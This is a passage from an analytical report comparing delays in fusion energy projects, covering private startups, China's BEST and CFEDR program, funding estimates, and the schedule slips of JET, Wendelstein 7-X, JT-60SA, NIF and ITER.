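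Tokamak Energy has published the best plasma results of the five. The British company's ST40, a compact tokamak shaped more like a cored apple than a ring, reached 9.6 keV, or about 110 million °C, in 2022, four years after the company had aimed to reach 100 million °C. ST40's confinement time was only 12 milliseconds, so its triple product was 6.3 × 10¹⁸. TFTR's 1995 record is about 125 times higher.

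First Light Fusion, another British company, fired projectiles at fuel targets. It had hoped to demonstrate energy gain by 2024, but in 2025 it gave up its plan to build its own power plant and turned to supplying its target technology to others. Pacific Fusion, an American company, was founded in 2023 and has had little time to miss deadlines. It compresses fuel with very large electrical pulses and hopes that by 2030 its machine will release more fusion energy than the whole system stores for each shot. It has raised $900 million and recently broke ground on a test facility in Albuquerque, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

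| Company or project | Started | Milestone | Promised | Achieved or now expected | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | 2013 | Power plant | 2019 | 2028 at the earliest | At least 2.5 |
| TAE | 1998 | Commercial plant | 2024 | Early 2030s | About 1.3 |
| General Fusion's LM26 | 2023 | Breakeven conditions | 2026 | 2028 | 1.7 |
| Tokamak Energy | 2009 | 100 million °C | 2018 | 2022 | 1.4 |
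| First Light | 2011 | Energy gain | 2024 | Own plant abandoned | None |
| Pacific Fusion | 2023 | Gain for whole system | 2030 | 2030 | Too early |

Most of these ratios are lower than ITER's, but they make the companies look better than they should. TAE had already existed for 21 years when it made the promise in the table, and those years are included in both the promised and the actual time, which lowers the ratio. Measured from 2019, its ratio would be about 2.4. The milestones also differ in difficulty, since reaching a temperature is much easier than opening a plant.

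These companies fell behind without a treaty or seven governments to slow them down. Most of them chose plasmas that physicists understand less well than tokamak plasmas, so they had to find out whether their concepts worked at all. Commonwealth Fusion Systems avoided much of that risk by starting from decades of public tokamak research. Private ownership did make it easier for the companies to change course than it is for ITER's members. First Light dropped its planned power plant, and Zap Energy, an American company that squeezes plasma with an electric current, decided to work on nuclear fission as well.

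### What the industry expects of itself

The Fusion Industry Association, which represents private developers, covered 56 companies in its 2026 annual survey. Those companies raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026), bringing the total raised so far to $14.24 billion. The money is concentrated in a few firms, and only five, all American, have raised more than $1 billion.

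In the same survey, 71% of companies expected the first fusion plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. In 2025 the figure was 84%, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. Some of the drop may come from changes in wording or in who answered. Physics World compares the 71% with a slightly lower share in 2021 and concludes that confidence has grown. Expected dates can slip within the 2030s without changing these figures. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of companies expecting the first plant only in the second half of the 2030s rose from seven to 14.

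The Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025) asked companies when they would deliver power to the grid themselves, and 31 of 41 said by 2035. It also asked when *any* company would do so, and only 24 of 45 said by 2035. A company that expects to succeed by 2035 should also expect at least one company to succeed by then. Not every company answered both questions, which could explain the gap, but companies seem to be more optimistic about themselves than about fusion as a whole.

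Private fusion companies have a financial incentive to sound optimistic. Investors rarely fund a plant that will open in 2050, and Neuhauser links Helion's $15.5 billion valuation to its promise to commercialize fusion years ahead of its competitors. A founder can believe a forecast and still have an incentive not to examine it too closely. Contracts with penalties make promises more expensive to break, and stock market listings bring more scrutiny, but most of the companies surveyed have neither.

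Failed companies also distort the survey's results because they stop answering. Three companies withdrew from the survey between 2025 and 2026, while six joined. A new company can promise a plant in ten years without having missed any deadlines, so newcomers can keep the industry's average forecast steady even while every older company falls behind schedule. Large projects can disappear too. Lockheed Martin, the American defense company, announced in 2014 that it expected a prototype of a truck-sized fusion reactor within five years, and later abandoned the work. A survey of today's companies leaves out that missed deadline, whereas ITER's missed deadlines remain on its record because ITER still exists.

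A better test would list the forecasts of every company that existed in, say, 2015, and count how many came true. The association's survey cannot be used for this because it began in 2021. It also misses some current companies. Fusion for Energy counted 77 in September 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies*, while the association surveyed 53 that year.

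### Whether one success would be enough

Sceptical physicists point out that no private company has published results from a plasma close to breakeven, although several have promised power plants within ten years. Before they can sell power, these companies also have to build reactors that survive years of neutron damage and, in most cases, breed their own tritium. Carter thinks a pilot plant is feasible in the 2030s but doubts that any company can solve these problems alone.

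The industry's reply is that most of the companies can fail without fusion failing. The association says that not every concept will succeed and that new technologies normally develop by testing many. The arithmetic looks encouraging. If N companies each have an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 56 companies and a chance of only 5% each, that comes to 94%.

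But the companies' chances are not independent. In the 2026 survey, 57% named neutron-resistant materials as a major long-term challenge and 52% named tritium supply. If the industry had only an even chance of solving such shared problems in time, the 94% would fall to 47%, and adding more companies could not raise it above 50%. Many of the 56 also have too little money to build a full-scale machine. In 2026 they estimated that making a plant commercially viable would take $2.7 billion on average, and only a few of them have raised that much.

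The argument is stronger for physics milestones such as a Q above 1, because companies are trying different machines and one's failure is only weak evidence that another will fail. This variety also gives private fusion an advantage over ITER, which has put most of its members' money into a single design. But the advantage comes from making many separate attempts, and governments can pay for those too.

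## China's national program: EAST, BEST and the planned demonstration reactor

China's government funds several fusion projects. Its main effort consists of four projects in Hefei, Anhui province: EAST, a tokamak that holds plasmas for many minutes; CRAFT, a campus of test facilities; BEST, a D-T tokamak under construction; and a planned demonstration reactor larger than ITER. The Institute of Plasma Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ASIPP) leads all four. Another state institute runs a tokamak in Chengdu, Sichuan province, and nuclear weapons scientists elsewhere in Sichuan appear to be building a very large laser fusion facility, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. China is also a member of ITER, the project that BEST could overtake.

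### EAST, HL-3 and the CRAFT test facilities

EAST started operating in 2006. Its operators study how to keep a hot plasma stable for long periods, which a power plant needs. On 20 January 2025 they held a plasma in H-mode at 100 million °C for 1,066 seconds, or almost 18 minutes. The French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 1,337 seconds the following month, according to Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends*, a comparison of five fusion programs published in July 2026. *China's top 10 breakthroughs in science and technology in 2025* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) calls EAST's result "high-quality burning", but EAST does not use D-T fuel and its plasma does not heat itself. The record is good evidence that Chinese operators can control a plasma and cool the machine around it for many minutes, but it has no bearing on Q, the ratio of fusion power to heating power.

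The Chengdu tokamak, HL-3, has come closer to fusion conditions. It belongs to the Southwestern Institute of Physics (SWIP), part of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), and made its first plasma in December 2020. *Introduction of Fusion Research Activities at SWIP* (Zhong, 2026) reports an ion temperature of 117 million °C and a triple product of 6.7 × 10¹⁹. This triple product is about a seventh of the idealized threshold for breakeven and a twelfth of TFTR's 1995 record, but roughly ten times the best result of Tokamak Energy's ST40. SWIP hopes to pass 10²⁰ by 2030.

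ASIPP began building CRAFT in 2019 to develop and test parts for the demonstration reactor before anyone orders them in quantity. The facility does not make plasma for fusion. In *Overview of Comprehensive Research fAcility for Fusion Technology (CRAFT)*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2025) ask, "The design is finished. Can we build it successfully?" They list 20 systems, covering magnets, power supplies, cooling, plasma heating, the divertor, tritium breeding and remote maintenance. By October 2025, a half-size model of the reactor's central magnet had reached its design current, and full-size divertor targets had survived 1,000 cycles at 20 MW per square metre.

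This approach could avoid some of ITER's worst delays. By the time ITER found its misshapen vessel sectors and corroded pipes, the same faults already affected many finished parts. A prototype can reveal such faults while only one part needs repair, but not mistakes that a manufacturer makes later.

### What BEST should do

BEST is between SPARC and ITER in size. Its ring has a radius of 3.6 metres, compared with 1.85 for SPARC, and its dimensions imply a plasma of about 150 cubic metres, roughly a fifth of ITER's. Its field of 6.15 tesla is only slightly stronger than ITER's 5.3. BEST's main coils use low-temperature superconductors, as ITER's do, and only its central magnet includes high-temperature superconductors (Chan, 2024, *Overview of CFETR Physics Design*).

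BEST is a better test than SPARC of whether one country can build faster than a consortium. If SPARC beats ITER, its magnets may be the reason, and BEST has no comparable advantage in its main coils. The test is still imperfect, because BEST is much smaller than ITER and its designers could learn from ITER's mistakes.

Chan presents three ways of running the machine. The last column gives the alpha particles' share of the heating.

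| Purpose | Q | Fusion power | Duration | Self-heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning plasma | 5 to 10 | 100–200 MW | About 10 seconds | 50–67% |
| Long pulses | About 1 | 20–40 MW | 100–1,000 seconds | 17% |
| Tritium breeding | About 0.3 | 10–20 MW | 1–4 hours | 6% |

These modes help explain why official sources give different values for BEST's Q. BEST will reach a high Q only in short pulses, so it will not match ITER's full target. Its tritium breeding tests will also be small. By ITER's estimate of tritium use, four hours at 20 MW would consume about 0.6 grams. Researchers could learn how to extract and reuse tritium, but they could not show that a power plant can produce all the tritium it needs.

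BEST exists partly because ITER is late. In a presentation, Chan estimated that ITER's deuterium-tritium results would come after 2040 and proposed a new tokamak to fill the gap before the demonstration reactor.

### Where construction stands

Work on the BEST campus began on 30 June 2023, according to *Overview and updates of the Burning Plasma Experimental Superconducting Tokamak (BEST)*. Crews installed the machine's 400-tonne base by 1 October 2025. The builders handed over the campus shortly before 1 October 2026, ahead of schedule according to the state news agency Xinhua (Chen 2026, *紧凑型聚变能实验装置项目园区交付使用*).

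The main machine has entered what the project calls nested assembly, in which crews put a thermal shield around the vacuum vessel, place the main magnet coils around both, and then install the equipment inside the vessel. Chen reports that by October four sections of the vessel were in place and the first set of main coils had passed its tests. The assembly of components delivered since July was more than half complete, according to Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026). Like SPARC's "80% complete", this figure is a poor guide to how much time remains.

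The project aims to finish construction by the end of 2027 and demonstrate D-T power generation around 2030. Global Times calls the 2027 date an estimate, but its source, a Chinese television report quoted in Cailian Press' *“人造太阳”建设，有新进展* (2026), uses a phrase closer to "strive to complete". Fusion for Energy expects first plasma in late 2027 or early 2028. Lian Hui, a scientist at ASIPP, told the New York Times that the schedule was "very tight" but that the team was confident of reaching its goals.

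### What "electricity" would mean

BEST could generate enough electricity to light a lamp without producing any net electricity. The break-even formula for a plant with no load except heating also gives the fraction of its heating systems' electricity that BEST could generate if it captured all its heat. With ITER's heating efficiency of 40% and a steam plant that converts a third of the heat, the fraction is 0.27 at a Q of 1 and 0.8 at a Q of 5. It reaches about 1.5 at a Q of 10, but BEST would run at that level for only about ten seconds, too short for a steam plant to settle into normal operation. In pulses long enough to generate steadily, BEST would recover about a quarter of the electricity its heating systems used, and its magnets, cooling and pumps would need additional electricity.

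The project's own wording is consistent with this. He and Dai (2026) report in *中国聚变加速迈向工程化BEST装置正加快建设* that BEST aims to achieve a net gain in *fusion power* (a Q above 1) and demonstrate power generation in 2030. Nuclear Engineering International writes that BEST should generate five times more energy than it consumes, but this confuses Q with the energy balance of the whole plant.

A small generator would still be an achievement, since no fusion machine has yet powered anything. It would test how to remove heat from a working D-T tokamak and use it to make electricity, whereas ITER will not make electricity from its heat. But it would not bring the cost of fusion power much closer to what customers will pay.

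### The 582-tonne coil is not for BEST

In June 2026, ASIPP completed tests of a 582-tonne magnet coil, the largest ever made for a fusion reactor. Several press accounts attribute the coil to BEST, including Williams's *The "artificial sun" China can be seen from space* (2026) and an article in Nuclear Engineering International.

However, *Overview of the CFETR Prototype TF Coil*, by Wu, Shen and colleagues, who made the coil, describes it as a full-size prototype for the demonstration reactor, built at CRAFT. It is 20.5 metres high, too large for BEST, whose plasma will be only about 4 metres high. The 16 such coils that the demonstration reactor needs would also be too heavy for BEST. Together they would weigh about 9,300 tonnes, but BEST's base has to support a total of just over 6,000.

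ASIPP's *New Breakthroughs Achieved in R&D of Fusion Reactor Superconducting Magnets* (2026) labels the coil correctly but is confusing about its stored energy. It gives 120 gigajoules, seemingly for the one magnet. Li and colleagues give the same figure for all 16 coils, and their values for inductance (L) and current (I) confirm it:

½ × L × I² = ½ × 26.3 × 95,600² ≈ 1.2 × 10¹¹ joules

One coil's share is therefore about 7.5 gigajoules. Testing the coil at full current was worthwhile, but it was tested without the pull of 15 neighboring coils, so the forces in a complete reactor remain untested.

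### A demonstration reactor that keeps growing

Chinese planners first called the large reactor the China Fusion Engineering Test Reactor (CFETR) and now call it the China Fusion Engineering Demonstration Reactor (CFEDR). A national team began designing it in 2011, and the design has become much larger since.

| Design | Radius | Field | Fusion power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFETR, 2014 | 5.7 m | 4.5–5 tesla | About 200 MW, later 1,000 MW |
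| CFETR, about 2020 | 7.2 m | 6.5 tesla | 1,000–2,000 MW |
| CFEDR, 2024 | 7.8 m | 6.5 tesla | 2,000–2,700 MW |
| CFEDR, 2026 | 8 m | 6 tesla | Over 2,500 MW |

The latest version looks more cautious in its physics, as ARC's does. In the 2024 design, Chan assumed that the plasma would hold its heat 44% to 63% longer than the standard rule predicts, at a density above the usual limit for tokamaks. The designers have since raised the plasma current from 13–15 million amperes to 20 million, which should make the reactor less dependent on the plasma holding its heat unusually well. They have also adopted pulsed operation for the main scenario.

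Eleven foreign experts from ITER, Germany, France, Britain, Switzerland and Japan reviewed the new design in Hefei in April 2026. They found it a credible path to a plant that produces net electricity, according to the French fusion institute IRFM (2026), three of whose researchers took part. The review is one of the few outside checks on China's plans, but IRFM reports no conclusions about cost or schedule.

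CFEDR should deliver more than 200 MW of net electricity from 1,500 to 3,000 MW of fusion power. That minimum is modest compared with the 400 MW that Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects from ARC's 1,100 MW of fusion power. CFEDR's main purpose is to show that one plant can make electricity, breed its own tritium and run at least half the time.

### Who decides and who pays

China's central government sets priorities through five-year plans. In the plan for 2026–2030, it named fusion a "future industry" and promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fusion and several other fields. State companies, provinces and cities supply much of the money.

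NEO Fusion, a company financed by the central government and Anhui province, backs BEST. CNNC set up a separate company, China Fusion Energy Company, in Shanghai in July 2025. Its shareholders include China National Petroleum Corporation, a national green development fund, and investors from Shanghai and Chengdu, Zhong reports. The company and SWIP are building new campuses in both cities and plan a high-field tokamak called HL-4.

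China's program is divided between ASIPP and CNNC, which each have their own tokamaks and plans. Sources differ on who would build the demonstration reactor. Fusion for Energy lists CFEDR as ASIPP's project, while Nuclear Engineering International expects China Fusion Energy Company to build the pilot reactors. This division can duplicate work, much as splitting components does at ITER. But both groups answer to one government, which can settle disputes between them, while the members of ITER's Council answer to seven governments.

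China's private companies are also building tokamaks. Energy Singularity, a Shanghai company, started the first tokamak with high-temperature superconducting magnets, HH70, in June 2024. It then built a magnet similar to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' in much less time, according to the New York Times. Dennis Whyte, a co-founder of Commonwealth, said that making it so quickly showed "really amazing skill". The International Atomic Energy Agency included the magnet in its 2025 review of world fusion (Energy Singularity, 2025). ENN, a private energy group, and Startorus Fusion both operate spherical tokamaks, the same compact type as ST40. A good magnet is only one part of a fusion machine, and none of the three companies is close to a Q of 1.

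### Comparing the money

Fusion for Energy estimates that China raised or committed more public money for fusion in 2022–2025 than any of the other four economies it studied.

| Billions of euros, 2022–2025 | Public | Private | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.97 | 2.41 | 7.38 |
| China | 5.45 | 1.50 | 6.94 |
| European Union | 2.99 | 0.34 | 3.34 |
| United Kingdom | 1.42 | 0.07 | 1.49 |
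| Japan | 1.07 | 0.14 | 1.21 |

Some totals differ slightly because of rounding. The public figures include components that members supply to ITER, but not their cash payments to it, which came to another €1.4 billion.

Because no common accounts exist, the table's figures combine government budgets, multi-year commitments, purchases of ITER components and companies' capital. They therefore don't show how much each economy spent. Fusion for Energy had so little information on China that it used the midpoint between a conservative estimate and a maximal one.

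Their treatment of state-controlled companies matters most. They classed €3.73 billion, or 68% of China's public total, as public support for commercial firms. Most of this is the registered capital of NEO Fusion and China Fusion Energy Company, about €1.9 billion each. Registered capital is the amount shareholders have committed to provide. They may not have paid it yet, and the companies may spend it over many years.

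Removing the €3.73 billion would leave China with €1.72 billion of public money, about a third of the American figure, and a total of €3.21 billion, just below the EU's. But removing all of it would understate China's spending, because BEST is under construction. Actual spending probably lies between the figures with and without the €3.73 billion, so the claim that China spends more public money on fusion than the United States is unproven. The same weakness affects the New York Times's comparison of the $2.1 billion invested in China Fusion Energy Company with one year of the US Energy Department's fusion budget.

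A euro also buys more construction work in China than in France or Massachusetts, so China could spend less in total and still fund a larger program.

### What China learned from ITER and from France

China has used what it learned from ITER at home, and ITER pays little attention to where its members use such knowledge. *The Magnetic Fusion Program in China* (Wan, ASIPP, 2014) listed China's ITER work on superconductors, coils, power supplies and wall components as research for CFETR too. By then, ASIPP had set up three production lines to enclose superconducting cable in metal jackets, and all the conductors China had made for ITER had passed their first tests. *The frontier and perspective for tokamak development* describes the later Chinese roadmap as relying on "participating, sharing and assimilating the techniques in ITER".

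Some of this experience came through Europe's share of the project. The EU was responsible for five of ITER's six horizontal ring coils but arranged for ASIPP to make one, a 400-tonne magnet called PF6. According to ITER, the EU and ASIPP began collaborating in 2016. A Chinese magnet scientist interviewed in *Mechanical effects* says that this work and the prototypes for CFETR led to great progress in CFETR's magnets.

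SWIP gained other experience by making all of ITER's magnet supports, which weigh more than 1,600 tonnes. In December 2025 it signed a contract to produce 57 tungsten-covered wall panels. It also belongs to a Chinese consortium that has won five ITER assembly contracts since 2019, so Chinese engineers are gaining paid experience assembling the world's largest tokamak while their colleagues assemble BEST.

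The New York Times reports that China also worked closely with France on its most modern tokamak. Richard Pitts, a physicist at ITER who has visited BEST, said China had learned a great deal from ITER and was now using that knowledge to make its own advances. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, rejected the idea that China was only copying.

It is hard to say how much this sped up BEST. China completed EAST in 2006, the year the members signed the ITER Agreement, so it already knew how to build a superconducting tokamak. ITER's main contribution was probably practice in making much larger parts to strict standards. China's components for ITER were also cheap, at about €0.43 billion in 2022–2025, or 8% of the country's estimated public fusion funding, and most of that money went to Chinese suppliers.

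China's program also benefits ITER's other members. Li and colleagues write that their experience with CRAFT allowed them to finish a test facility for ITER's coils within a year. More than 80 scientists from ITER and abroad have taken part in experiments on HL-3 since 2024. European researchers helped write the research plan for BEST, and EUROfusion and ASIPP intend to run experiments on it together.

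### Dates kept and dates missed

Almost all the news about BEST comes from the institute that is building it or from state media, which announce the milestones they reach but seldom explain missed ones. China has published nothing on BEST like the European Court of Auditors' reports or GAO's analysis of American costs. Foreign visitors confirm that construction is real and fast. Pitts saw little more than an empty platform in January 2024, and by late 2025 the New York Times described the site as half finished.

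But the large reactor, CFETR, has fallen behind its original schedule. In the 2014 draft roadmap, Wan's colleagues planned to start building it in 2020 and finish in 2030. In December 2018 China Daily reported that construction would start before 2021 and large-scale experiments before 2035. In April 2022 an ASIPP deputy director said only that he hoped to start "as soon as possible" after the compact machine that became BEST (Global Times (2022)). Nuclear Engineering International now expects construction to begin in the late 2020s.

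| Project and milestone | Counted from | First date | Present date | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFETR/CFEDR, start of construction | 2011 | 2020 | About 2028 | 1.9 |
| CFETR/CFEDR, completion | 2011 | 2030 | 2035 at the earliest | At least 1.3 |
| CRAFT, completion | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 or later | At least 1.2 |
| BEST, completion | 2023 | 2027 | 2027 | 1.0 |

CRAFT's ratio reflects the large coil, which ASIPP planned to test in 2025 and accepted in June 2026. CFEDR's date of 2035 is doubtful. In 2018 the planners allowed about 14 years between the start of construction and the first experiments. The start seems to have slipped since then without a change to the end date, and starting in 2028 would leave seven years for a reactor larger than ITER.

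Having a single government in charge did not keep CFETR, China's largest fusion project, on schedule. The delay came before construction, because the government had not yet approved the reactor. The delay can partly be defended as a sensible change of plan. The first version of CFETR was a 200 MW machine due in 2030, and BEST should reach the same power and be complete three years earlier. However, CFETR was also supposed to run continuously and make all its own tritium.

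BEST's perfect ratio deserves some caution too, because it is measured from groundbreaking, when the physics design was already complete, whereas ITER's is measured from the treaty. ASIPP also still faces the hardest step, going from a finished machine to a D-T power demonstration in about three years. ITER allows five years between the start of research and D-T operation. China has little experience with D-T fuel, and Zhong names D-T experiments on HL-3 as SWIP's next important task. ASIPP's director, Song Yuntao, called BEST a step into uncharted territory with major engineering and physics challenges, according to the Hefei Institutes of Physical Science (2025).

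BEST could fall well behind schedule and still achieve D-T fusion before ITER. If the demonstration took twice as long as planned, counting from 2023, it would come in 2037, two years before ITER is due to start using D-T fuel. BEST would lose that lead if the demonstration took about 2.3 times as long as planned, assuming no further delays to ITER.

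## Other fusion machines built by one nation or by several

Four large fusion machines that already work allow a rough check on whether being run by a consortium makes a project late. European countries built JET together, and Japan and Europe share the tokamak JT-60SA. A German institute built Wendelstein 7-X, and the US government built the National Ignition Facility. JET, backed by 11 nations, kept closest to its schedule, while the two machines with a single builder took almost twice as long as promised.

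### JET: a late start and a punctual finish

JET (the Joint European Torus) began with a design team of about 25 people, who gathered in September 1973 at Culham, Britain's fusion laboratory in Oxfordshire. They hoped to get construction money at the beginning of 1976 and to start the machine in 1980, as Green reported in *The JET Project* (1975).

The design was ready in 1975, but the governments could not agree on where to build it. The six candidate sites included Cadarache in France, where ITER now stands. The European Commission proposed its own research center at Ispra in Italy, but Britain, France and Germany opposed it. Sheffield (1983) recounts in *The Joint European Torus* that disputes over the site and the management structure nearly ended the project. Ministers chose Culham in Britain in October 1977. Sheffield's chronology of the decision also lists Britain's help to Germany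 in ending an aircraft hijacking in Mogadishu a week earlier.

The members founded the JET Joint Undertaking in June 1978, and construction then went almost exactly to plan. The European Commission's *On the Status of JET* (1980) gave early 1983 as the expected starting date, and JET made its first plasma on 25 June 1983. Counted from 1978, its slip ratio is 1.0. Counted from the start of design, it is

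(1983 − 1973) / (1980 − 1973) ≈ 1.4

The lower figure is the fairer comparison with ITER's, because ITER's count also starts at the founding agreement, after its members had settled their own dispute over the site. Most of JET's three-year delay came before construction, because the money arrived about two and a half years later than the designers had hoped.

Costs also stayed close to the original estimate. The Commission reported that the estimate for construction had risen about 4% at constant prices, from 184.6 to 191.4 million European units of account (a forerunner of the euro). High inflation pushed the cash figure to 263.1 million. The project had also underestimated the cost of its measuring instruments, at 4.7 million instead of 19 million. Including the extra money the Commission still expected to need for them, the real increase was 10–12%.

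JET's experiments fell further behind schedule than its construction. *The Scientific Programme of JET* (Gibson, 1983) gave 1988 as the planned date for using deuterium-tritium (D-T) fuel. The JET Joint Undertaking's *Progress Report 1983* (1984) moved it to mid-1989. JET first released a significant amount of fusion energy in November 1991 and produced its record 16 MW in 1997, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Milestones*. Counting from 1978, the original plan allowed ten years to reach D-T operation. The first D-T experiments took 1.3 times that long, and the record took 1.9 times.

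JET's physics results also fell short of early hopes. Gibson described a final phase in which alpha particles would supply most of the heat in the plasma's core. At JET's best Q of 0.67, alpha particles supplied about 12% of the plasma's total heating.

### Wendelstein 7-X: one institute, nine years late

Wendelstein 7-X, in Greifswald, northern Germany, is a stellarator. Like a tokamak, it holds plasma in a ring, but it twists the magnetic field with specially shaped coils instead of a large current in the plasma. This makes the plasma easier to keep stable for long periods. Thomas Klinger, the project's scientific director, compared a stellarator to holding a broomstick in your fist and a tokamak to balancing it on a finger. The main difficulty is making the coils.

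The project officially started in 1996 with completion due in 2006. ITER's *The stellarator renaissance* reports that the schedule slipped by eight years, to 2014, and that the cost doubled from €500 million. The machine first operated in 2015, according to Wegener, so its slip ratio is

(2015 − 1996) / (2006 − 1996) = 1.9

That may be generous, because *Lessons learned from W7-X*, a project history by Bosch, appears to show earlier target dates of 1999 (set in 1991) and 2004 (set in 1995). Counting from 1991 would give a ratio of 3.0, higher than ITER's, but 1996 is the better starting point because the EU did not approve the funding until March of that year.

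The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, a German research institute, designed the machine and managed its construction. The EU, the German federal government and two German states funded it, but they did not divide the machine among themselves, and the institute made the technical decisions.

The main cause of the delay was the machine's novelty. Freire-Gormaly, Gittens and Zhang, in *Project Management Lessons Learned from Building the Wendelstein 7-X*, point out that no manufacturer had the expertise to make the components. Many of the twisted coils failed their first high-voltage tests and had to go back to the factory. As at ITER, progress became steadier later. Bosch reported that most delays had built up early and that the project had then gone more than four years without another major one.

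When the machine started operating in 2015, it could heat a plasma for only six seconds, against a design goal of 30 minutes. It needed several rounds of upgrades. By 2019 it had reached 100 seconds at low power.

### JT-60SA: a short circuit after assembly

JT-60SA, in Naka, Japan, is the largest superconducting tokamak now operating. Japan and the EU began the project in 2007 under an agreement to cooperate on fusion research alongside ITER. Like ITER's members, they contributed finished components, but only two partners had to agree on changes.

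The builders completed JT-60SA in 2020 and expected the first plasma that autumn, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. In March 2021, the current in one of the large ring coils shot up during a high-voltage test. Yamauchi (2025) attributes the short circuit to weak insulation at the coil's joints. Fusion for Energy's *Team spirit, resilience, and adaptability key to JT-60SA repairs* reports that European and Japanese engineers then found 90 places that needed repair, some hard to reach in the finished machine.

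The repairs took about a year. JT-60SA's *Integrated Commissioning Status on 09.07.2021* (2021) gave a hoped-for restart date of around February 2022, but full commissioning resumed only in 2023, after the repairs and changes to the power supplies. The machine produced its first plasma on 23 October 2023. The plasma current passed one million amperes before the end of the year, according to Garcia (2026).

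Measured against the date expected in 2020, the slip ratio is

(2023 − 2007) / (2020 − 2007) ≈ 1.2

This is a minimum, because it is measured from a forecast made in 2020, 13 years into the project, and so leaves out any earlier delays. World Nuclear News' *Japan and EU mark first plasma from JT-60SA fusion device* puts the total cost at about €560 million, but without an initial budget on the same basis, the increase can't be calculated.

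Poor insulation is a manufacturing fault that a national project could also have had. Joint ownership might have slowed the repair, but nothing in the project's account suggests that the partners delayed each other.

### The National Ignition Facility: one government and its own confusion

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) compresses fuel pellets with 192 laser beams. The US Department of Energy pays for it mainly to study nuclear weapons without testing them, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California built it. The department approved the project in 1993 for completion in 2002. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) tracks what happened to the plan:

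| Estimate | Total cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $2.07 billion | 2002 |
| 1997 | $2.24 billion | 2004 |
| 2000, Department of Energy | $3.26 billion | 2008 |
| 2000, GAO | $3.89 billion | 2008 |

The laboratory finished NIF in 2009 for $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010). Counting from 1993, completion took 16 years instead of the planned nine, a slip ratio of 1.8.

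The scientific goal slipped much further. Livermore expected to achieve ignition, meaning more fusion energy out than laser energy in, by 2003. It did so in December 2022. That gives a ratio of 2.9, or 2.6 using 2004, which the department later called the earliest possible year. Management explains part of the delay before 2009, but the 13 years after that had more to do with physics.

GAO blamed poor management at the laboratory and weak oversight by the department. Officials admitted they had known the first budget was too low. They accepted it because they thought Congress would refuse to pay more. The budget allowed 15% for unforeseen costs, but outside engineers considered 25–35% realistic. Construction began while researchers were still developing essential parts of the laser, so builders later had to make expensive changes. The project manager had never run a large project and did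 not control the research that NIF depended on.

NIF also lacked a clear line of command, even though only one government was involved. One branch of the department paid for it, but the official who supervised the work on site reported to another branch. Laboratory staff told GAO that they did not really know whom they answered to.

Bad news was therefore slow to reach senior officials. In December 1998 an engineer told the laboratory's laser director that NIF was $100–400 million over budget and 12 to 18 months late. In March 1999, about two dozen senior managers agreed with the engineer. That month, outside reviewers, whom nobody had told about the problems, called NIF by far the best managed federal project they had seen. In June the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, publicly declared the project on time and within budget, and he didn't learn the truth until August.

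A task force that Richardson appointed concluded that "no one gets a passing grade on NIF management", according to AIP's *Reports Blame Mismanagement for NIF Delay and Cost Overruns* (2000). Reviewers found much the same failings at ITER, so they are not unique to consortiums.

But NIF's owner, the US Department of Energy, corrected its mistakes faster than ITER did. Within about a year of learning of the problem, the department had changed the management, produced a provisional new schedule and let the laboratory hire experienced engineering firms. At ITER, about six years passed between the first critical assessment in 2009 and the arrival of a new director-general in 2015.

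### The ratios compared

| Machine and milestone | Builder | Launch | Promised | Achieved or now expected | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JET, first plasma | 11 European nations | 1978 | 1983 | 1983 | 1.0 |
| JET, D-T fuel | 11 European nations | 1978 | 1988 | 1991 | 1.3 |
| JT-60SA, first plasma | Japan and the EU | 2007 | 2020 (late forecast) | 2023 | At least 1.2 |
| NIF, completion | US government | 1993 | 2002 | 2009 | 1.8 |
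| Wendelstein 7-X, first operation | German institute | 1996 | 2006 | 2015 | 1.9 |
| NIF, ignition | US government | 1993 | 2003 | 2022 | 2.9 |
| ITER, D-T fuel | Seven members | 2006 | 2027 | 2039 | 1.6 |
| ITER, start of research | Seven members | 2006 | 2016 | 2034 | 2.8 |

Costs followed a similar pattern. The cost of JET grew by about 10%, NIF by about 70%, Wendelstein 7-X by about 100%, and the EU's share of ITER's construction by about 140%. The NIF and Wendelstein figures are not adjusted for inflation, so their real increases were probably smaller.

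The joint machines are at both ends of the range for first operation, with the national ones in between, so international projects are not always later. ITER's particular form of cooperation may still have slowed it down, and JET is the best case for testing that.

The obvious alternative explanation for the delays is the novelty of the parts. JET used water-cooled copper coils, which manufacturers knew how to make. Wendelstein 7-X, NIF and ITER all needed parts that nobody had made before, and all three ran very late.

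### Why JET avoided ITER's trouble

JET's members put cash into a common budget and let one team spend it. The Council of the European Communities' *On the establishment of the Joint European Torus (JET), Joint Undertaking* (1978) placed the project's money and staff under a single management that was "entirely responsible" for carrying it out. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) paid 80% of the cost, Britain's atomic energy authority paid 10% as host, and most of the other members shared the remaining 10%.

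The team invited bids from firms that the members nominated, and a committee of members approved the large contracts. If the team wanted to change a component, it could deal directly with the manufacturer, whereas at ITER such a request has to go through a domestic agency.

JET's members also accepted an uneven distribution of work. By the end of 1979, British firms had won 55% of the value of JET's larger contracts, German firms 20%, Italian firms 9% and French firms 8%, according to the JET Joint Undertaking's *Annual Report 1979* (1980). A minister had told Parliament that Britain expected to pay only about a quarter of the cost if it hosted the machine (Hansard, 1976). Many of the early contracts were for buildings, which favored local firms. ITER's members, by contrast, insisted on guaranteed shares of the manufacturing.

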